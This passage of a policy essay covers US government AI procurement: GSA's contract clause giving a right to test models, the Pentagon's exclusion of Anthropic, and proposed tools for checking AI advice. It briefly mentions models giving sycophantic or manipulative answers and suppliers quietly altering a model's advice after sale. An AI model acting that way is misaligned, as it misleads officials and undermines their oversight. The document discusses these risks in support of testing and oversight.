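Missing records also make checking tools harder to justify. A department can't show that a second model caught errors if nobody kept the conflicting answers. Redbox stored its data for only 30 days, and even its administrators could not read it. That protected confidential work, but it also prevented later study of whether users compared models.

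### The right to test a model

Since October 2026, a new clause in GSA contracts has given the US government an explicit right to test the language models it buys. An executive order of July 2025 is part of the background. It requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", which broadly means the models must be truthful and ideologically neutral.

GSA published a draft AI procurement rule in June 2026. *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026) reports that GSA took comments until 3 August. It received more than 75. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes the main objections. Palantir, which sells platforms that run other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for a model it doesn't control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule.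 Nvidia worried instead that the draft would impose duties on developers who publish open models and may never deal with the government. It argued that these developers could not comply, so the government would lose access to their models.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, added that its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality or make suppliers reveal as many intermediate steps as the draft required. These companies have a commercial interest in lighter requirements. But a reseller can't vouch for a model it can't inspect, and a rule that drove out open-weight models would remove the ones that outsiders can examine most closely.

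GSA changed a good deal in response. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) sets out the final terms. The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to make its model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and it may suspend the model at any time. If the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failings, the contractor pays no more than 25% of the order's value towards the cost of removing the system, or $500,000 on a $2 million order.

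The clause took effect on 19 October. It covers chatbots, agents and office software in which a language model is an important feature, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It overrides conflicting terms of service, so suppliers can't use their standard conditions to block a test it allows. GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts on 6 November. A formal rule is to follow, with another round of public comment.

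Most references to "unbiased AI principles" have gone, though contractors must still supply related documents and testing methods on request. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, calls the requirement technically and contractually unworkable and welcomes the cuts. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "ideological content" means. She fears that officials could apply the label to whatever they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter text leaves less, but still some, room for political pressure on suppliers.

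The principles may also be worth keeping. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* calls truth-seeking and neutrality great requirements and suggests refining them and putting them into law. It also considers current methods of measuring such qualities insufficient, which is the main weakness of the new right to test. The published terms name what the government may test for, but they don't specify which questions to ask or how much bias is too much.

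A supplier must tell the government within seven days about any material change that increases bias or makes answers less truthful. A department that produces 200 AI-assisted briefs a month could send out nearly 50 in that time. The supplier may also not notice the problem if the bias affects only one policy area. A department could rerun a fixed set of its own questions every week to look for changes, whether or not the supplier has reported any.

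Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, highlights another part of the clause, which gives the buyer notice of a model change, access to the replacement model and a chance to test it. With both models available, an adviser could ask each one last month's questions and see which recommendations changed. Zava suggests that private companies copy the arrangement but warns that they may lack GSA's bargaining power.

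### The exclusion of Anthropic

The US military has fewer models to compare than civilian agencies do, because the Pentagon designated Anthropic, Claude's developer, a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) traces the dispute to Anthropic's request for assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

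On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A month earlier, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

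The government's worry is serious, because a supplier that can alter a model after the sale could also alter the advice it gives, and an official would struggle to notice. But most suppliers of closed models can do this, including those the Pentagon still uses. Excluding Anthropic removes the risk from one company and makes it harder to use Claude to detect the same behaviour in another company's model.

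An analyst with models from four suppliers can compare six pairs. If she loses access to one supplier, she can compare only three. She probably loses less than half of the independent evidence, though, because the leading models share so many errors.

Claude may be harder to replace for policy questions, because it was one of the few models in Pradhan and colleagues' tests that usually gave no verdict on contested issues. Microsoft's Critique and Model Council also pair GPT with Claude, so a military office would presumably need a version with a different second model.

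Civilian agencies are in a different position from the military. FedScoop has reported that the General Services Administration expanded its discount agreement with Anthropic, so a diplomat and a military officer working on the same crisis could have different models available to check the same claim.

### Tools that could be built

Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* summarises design sketches, which are short descriptions of tools that developers could try to build. The proposals go well beyond a second chatbot. Four of these tools would directly help someone reading AI advice, and all four exist at least in part.

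Provenance tracing would let a reader click on a claim and see where it came from and how robust it is. It is the closest to practical use, since DBT Assist already links its answers to a page and other products cite sources. A page reference shows where the 12% take-up figure appears, but not whether the evaluation had copied it from a press release. Readers can trace a claim to its origin only if every organisation that passed it on kept a record.

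Rhetoric highlighting would flag sentences that are persuasive but misleading, or that misrepresent the work they cite. Misrepresented citations are easier to detect, because a program can compare the sentence with the cited passage. Tools that detect misleading persuasion exist mainly as research prototypes, such as those of Smith and colleagues and Poonsiriwong and colleagues, which are not yet reliable enough for routine use.

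Reliability tracking would show how often a person's or organisation's past statements on a subject proved correct, with a warning for those with poor records. This already works for forecasters, whose predictions can be checked against what happened. It would be harder for a landlords' association, which may have made only ten checkable claims about insulation. If eight were right, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 50% to over 90%. A warning could also lead readers to dismiss a true claim because of who made it, as some of the models in Loi's study seemed to do.

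Forethought describes "epistemic virtue evals", tests that would measure whether a model avoids bias, sycophancy and manipulation. It also imagines a "pedantic mode", in which a model avoids even ambiguously misleading statements. Researchers have built many tests of single traits, including several of the sycophancy and manipulation tests described above, but a department can't look up a trusted overall score before it chooses a model for policy advice. A model could also pass such a test and still omit the most important study.

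Forethought argues that AI models were the main obstacle to such tools two years ago, but that many useful tools could now run on existing models if somebody paid to develop them. It expects that as AI takes over more of the development, persuading people to trust and adopt the right tools will become a bigger problem. Redbox's history partly supports this, since its developers could get a copy running in a new department within a month but found it harder to secure a lasting place for it in government.

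### Ways to get tools into use sooner

Vaintrob argued in April 2025 that slow adoption is dangerous because pressure to use AI builds up until a crisis forces agencies to adopt it in a hurry, with little time for testing and less bargaining power over suppliers. Vaintrob's evidence included surveys in which public employees used AI less than most Americans did, but by late 2025 Gallup found them using it about as much as private-sector employees. The argument still applies to testing and supervising AI, because an agency can give its staff a chatbot long before it learns to detect the chatbot's errors.

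To shorten the wait, Vaintrob recommends a fast track for systems the government has already vetted, standard contract terms, and letting one agency's security authorization count in another. Shared platforms such as USAi do some of this. A government could do the same for checking tools by approving two or three citation checkers in advance, so that a department could switch one on without starting a new purchase.

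Vaintrob also suggests emergency teams of outside AI experts who could join the government temporarily after a sudden rush to adopt AI. Such a team might spend its first days finding out which briefs relied on a faulty model and setting up a second model to recheck them. Vaintrob argues that safeguards for these situations should be very easy to use, because overstretched agencies drop burdensome ones when they need them most.

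A sceptic can object that even if outside experts prepare for a crisis in advance, they still need the government's approval to help during it. The experts need clearance, their tools need authorization and a contract, and staff have to learn to use the tools. If each step takes as long as usual, the outsiders may be no faster than a government team that starts from nothing.

The best reply is that a government can complete most of those steps beforehand. It could give the experts security clearance in a quiet year, sign a contract that costs little until someone uses it, and run the tools on old briefs twice a year. Officials would learn during those exercises that, for example, the checker can't open a common type of file. This weakens the objection considerably, but a team outside government can't make these preparations alone. An agency has to agree to them and needs a budget for something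 it may never use.

Forethought would also require governments to log their use of AI comprehensively and treat the logs as federal records, which goes much further than the National Archives' guidance. Suppliers often can't keep these logs, because government contracts commonly forbid them to retain the data. Forethought wants software to flag suspicious AI behaviour in the logs to oversight bodies, and more capacity for Congress's auditors to examine AI in national security. The logs would also show whether officials ever use a second model to check the first.

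A complete log would be an obvious target for spies, and officials who know that it records even their half-formed questions may turn to unapproved tools. A department could reduce both problems by logging only the AI work behind formal submissions and limiting who can read the log. Forethought acknowledges that some of its rules might slow adoption and prefers those that add real protection without much loss of capability.

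Another drawback of faster adoption is greater dependence on AI. Officials who rely on it every day may lose the ability to work without it, and an agency that can't work without its supplier is in a poor position to challenge that supplier. Vaintrob accepts that growing reliance could weaken the government's oversight of AI companies, and that even gradual adoption might make officials complacent about the risks or eager to automate more than they can safely manage.

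Forethought's answer to trust lock-in is to get good tools into use before worse ones. This may affect which tool officials come to depend on, but it doesn't mean they will depend on it any less.

Contracts can help departments avoid depending on one AI provider. Zava recommends securing notice of a model's withdrawal and the right to export data when signing, and keeping a working fallback. In their July letter, the companies defending open-weight models argued that such models help users avoid being tied to one provider, though several signatories also sell closed models. Redbox's users moved to other AI assistants when those arrived, which gives some support to the idea that officials can change tools but doesn't show that they can still work without one. A department could test this by having staff occasionally write a brief without AI and comparing its quality and the time it took with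 those of other briefs.
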